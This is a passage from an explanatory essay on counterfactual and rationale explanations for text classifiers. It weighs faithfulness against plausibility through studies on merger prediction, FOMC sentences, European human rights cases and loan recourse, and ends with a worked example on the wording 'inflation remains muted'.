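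Here $F$ means that the explanation is faithful and $A$ that the expert approves of it. The last fraction determines how far approval should change our minds. The following figures are invented:

- If the model mostly uses the same cues as experts, they might approve of 80% of faithful explanations and 40% of unfaithful ones. Approval then doubles the odds that an explanation is faithful.
- If the generator makes everything look sensible, they might approve of 90% of both. Approval then means nothing.
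- If the model relies on cues that experts don't know about, they might approve of 30% of faithful explanations and 60% of unfaithful ones. Approval then halves the odds.

The merger task may be of the last kind, since the best model predicted 89% of the outcomes correctly, while the finance and economics participants recruited by Yang and colleagues predicted only 64%. Their 50 questionnaires of ten deals each were enough to cover the whole test set, so the model must have been right, and the participant wrong, on at least 25% of the deals. A faithful explanation of those predictions could easily mention something a finance expert would dismiss. Even a much simpler model that used only weighted word counts got 82% right, so individual words seem to contain a lot of information that the participants missed.

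Some of the influential words look strange. "Line" is the second-strongest sign of a completed deal, and "flag" is the third-strongest sign of a rumour. These could be real cues, perhaps parts of stock phrases, or quirks of the wording in one news database. An explanation that names them is faithful in either case. Testing the classifier on reports from another source would help show whether the cues are useful. People who work on mergers might also have done better than the students and academics in the study.

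In central bank text, by contrast, a sentence is hawkish only if informed people read it that way. A classifier can apply that judgement more consistently than a person, but it can't show that all those readers are wrong. If a counterfactual of an FOMC sentence surprises central bankers, it is therefore more likely to reflect a fault than an insight, though the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that the fault may lie in the explanation method rather than the classifier.

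### Legal experts and extracted rationales

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared faithfulness scores directly with expert assessments in a study of human rights cases, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a classifier to predict from a case document whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract rationales, which are passages that support the prediction. Rationales aren't counterfactuals, because they select parts of the original text without changing it.

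The researchers scored the rationales by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A rationale is sufficient if the classifier stays confident when it sees nothing else, and comprehensive if the classifier loses confidence when the rationale is missing. Let $p$ be the classifier's confidence in its original prediction given the full text, $p_R$ given only the rationale, $p_{-R}$ given everything else, and $p_0$ given a blank text. When confidence falls in each case, the scores simplify to

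$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{p_R-p_0}{p-p_0}\qquad\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{p-p_{-R}}{p-p_0}$$

For example, if the confidence is 0.9 with the full text, 0.8 with only the rationale, 0.7 with the rationale removed and 0.5 with a blank text, sufficiency is 0.75 and comprehensiveness is 0.5.

For the expert test, one lawyer read the facts of ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second lawyer saw only the passages extracted by the first lawyer and by both methods, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

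| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both expert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of the techniques tested, but the lawyer still rejected most of its rationales. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. But the lawyer's main complaint was that the passages were incomprehensible. Many were fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28", while the first lawyer had marked whole paragraphs or long parts of them. Nobody can tell from a fragment like that whether the classifier's reason was legally sound. The result supports the demand for readable explanations, but it is weaker evidence of whether lawyers would reject the same content in complete sentences.

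The faithfulness scores aren't conclusive either. ISR's sufficiency is barely better than random selection, and when the researchers removed the selected words and retrained the classifier to see how much worse it became, neither method came first. Because one lawyer judged only ten cases, the study is best read as a warning that high faithfulness scores don't guarantee an explanation a specialist can use. Counterfactuals should be less fragmented because they keep the surrounding text, but a lawyer might find a one-word edit just as irrelevant.

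### Learning from the closest change

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, found that people learned less about a model from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. They had expected the opposite, since plausible counterfactuals show realistic examples. Players of their online game chose how many leaves of five plants to feed to a pack of aliens, and a decision tree determined how the pack grew. After every second round, the players saw which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest better choice, while the other saw only better choices that occurred in the model's training data, a simple form of statistical plausibility.

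The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed 74 after excluding careless players, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group had larger packs by the end of the 12 rounds, with a difference of 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Judging by the published test statistics, only one of these two results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 12 rounds, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game ($p=0.112$). The researchers also excluded more players from the plausible group (16 of 50) than from the closest group (10 of 50), which could have affected the comparison.

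The players didn't notice any advantage, and both groups rated the feedback as similarly helpful and usable. The closest group was no better at naming the plants that mattered. It got 2.9 out of five right, against 3.2 for the plausible group, and only the plausible group did significantly better than chance on that question. The closest counterfactuals seem to have helped people act well but not explain their choices.

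Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find an alternative more plausible when it resembles what they actually did, so the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible to players. Larger changes may also be harder to think about. Both ideas are reasonable, but the game was unusually favourable to small changes. Players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they couldn't benefit from realism as a central banker might. And because the smallest possible change was one leaf, the closest counterfactual was always visibly different, unlike the changes in adversarial images. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that realistic examples teach novices better, but we can't infer from it what experts need.

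### What each purpose requires

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that faithfulness and plausibility are useful for different purposes. Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve when the purpose is clear.

| Purpose | Indispensable | Can be relaxed | Harm from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a model's faults | Faithfulness | Both kinds of plausibility | A polished text hides the fault |
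| Auditing | Faithfulness, including for traits people can't change | Expert plausibility | An unfair model passes |
| Advising a person | A flip by the model in use, through a realistic change | A full picture of what the model has learned | The person makes the change and is refused again |
| Helping an expert judge one case | Faithfulness and a readable change | Agreement with the expert's own view | The expert accepts a wrong prediction |
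| Producing training data | The correct true label | Faithfulness to the current classifier | The next model learns wrong labels |

Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, make a similar comparison but would disagree about what finding faults requires. They require plausibility when the aim is to understand how a system behaves on realistic inputs, because nonsensical edits could hide meaningful biases in noise. They drop the requirement only when testing how well a system withstands strange or hostile inputs.

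Their concern is fair, but a nonsensical edit can also reveal a fault that affects real inputs. After seeing the sentence about "balanced inflation", a developer could search the real minutes for hawkish sentences containing "balanced" and count how many the classifier misclassifies. Plausibility is useful at this later stage for judging how much damage the fault does.

An auditor has to look at changes that nobody could act on. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give an example with two counterfactuals for a loan applicant. In one, the applicant needs $10,000 more income to get the loan. In the other, $1,000 more and a different gender would be enough. Together they point to gender bias, but a generator limited to achievable changes would never produce the second one.

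An auditor should also be wary of explanations supplied by the organisation under audit. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations made 47 law students trust an unfair model for bail decisions more. Explanations citing acceptable grounds for bail may have reassured the students because law students know which grounds are acceptable. Auditors should therefore run the generator themselves, keep the failed attempts and check the edits on the model.

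Someone who wants a loan has less use for the model's quirks. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, point out that a counterfactual that fails to produce the promised outcome wastes the applicant's effort and may expose the lender to legal liability. Even a plausible suggestion must therefore be run through the lender's current model to confirm that it changes the decision. The change must also be achievable and consistent, so advice to change occupation, for instance, should allow for the effect on income.

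The form of the advice also matters. In an experiment with 252 lay people and mock loan decisions, VanNostrand and colleagues compared single values with ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. People who saw ranges understood the system better and were more confident in their answers. With a single value, applicants don't know what happens if they miss it slightly, but the method used to produce the ranges in this study guarantees the new outcome anywhere inside them.

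An expert deciding a single case needs to know whether to rely on the model's prediction for that case. Satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people learn to predict the output of an app that estimates whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Counterfactuals such as "if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5" produced more satisfaction and trust than plain statements of the cause, but no better predictions. The participants weren't experts, but a doctor could likewise feel better informed without getting any better at spotting the model's mistakes.

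Some experts may also see no reason to consider a hypothetical case. In *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) held think-aloud sessions with eight sitting US state judges to study how they respond to counterfactuals for a tool that assesses defendants before trial. The objection in the title applies equally to the most plausible counterfactual and to an odd one, since a judge has to decide about the actual defendant. Telling such users directly which facts the prediction depends on may help them more, with counterfactuals used in the background to check that statement.

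The classifier's prediction matters least when counterfactuals are used as training data. If a developer adds the "balanced inflation" sentence to the training set with the classifier's label, neutral, the next classifier will learn the same mistake. People should check the labels, and the sentences should resemble those the new model will process. Counterfactual training is an exception because the classifier learns from the implausible counterfactuals.

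### One sentence, two counterfactuals

An auditor and a policy analyst can need different rewrites of the same sentence, even with the same classifier and target class. *Op-Fed* mentions a sentence containing "inflation remains muted" that an existing dataset labels dovish. Suppose a classifier has learned to label any sentence with the word "muted" dovish, and it labels the other sentences below neutral. The original sentence is "The Committee noted that inflation remains muted", and the target class is neutral.

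We can decide what an informed reader would say by using the label definitions in *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026), a benchmark that includes FOMC sentences.

| Sentence | Classifier | Informed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "The Committee noted that inflation remains muted" | Dovish | Dovish |
| For the auditor: "The Committee noted that inflation remains low" | Neutral | Dovish |
| For the analyst: "The Committee noted that inflation remains close to its objective" | Neutral | Neutral |
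| The auditor's next test: "The Committee noted that opposition to higher rates remains muted" | Dovish | Hawkish |

The auditor wants to know what the classifier relies on. Changing "muted" to "low" barely alters the meaning, so a central banker would rate this rewrite poorly as an example of a neutral sentence. But that mismatch makes the rewrite useful to the auditor, because it suggests that the classifier responds to the word rather than the level of inflation. The sentence about opposition to higher rates then confirms that "muted" can produce a serious error.

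The analyst is drafting a statement and wants wording that both the classifier and human readers will take as neutral. For this purpose, the sentence about inflation being close to its objective is the better counterfactual. It changes more words and says something different about the economy, so the analyst can use it only if it is true.

Swapping the two rewrites would mislead both people. The auditor would see a sensible change from muted inflation to inflation near its objective, and might conclude that the classifier can distinguish the two. The analyst would replace "muted" with "low", get the neutral label, and publish a sentence that investors still read as dovish.
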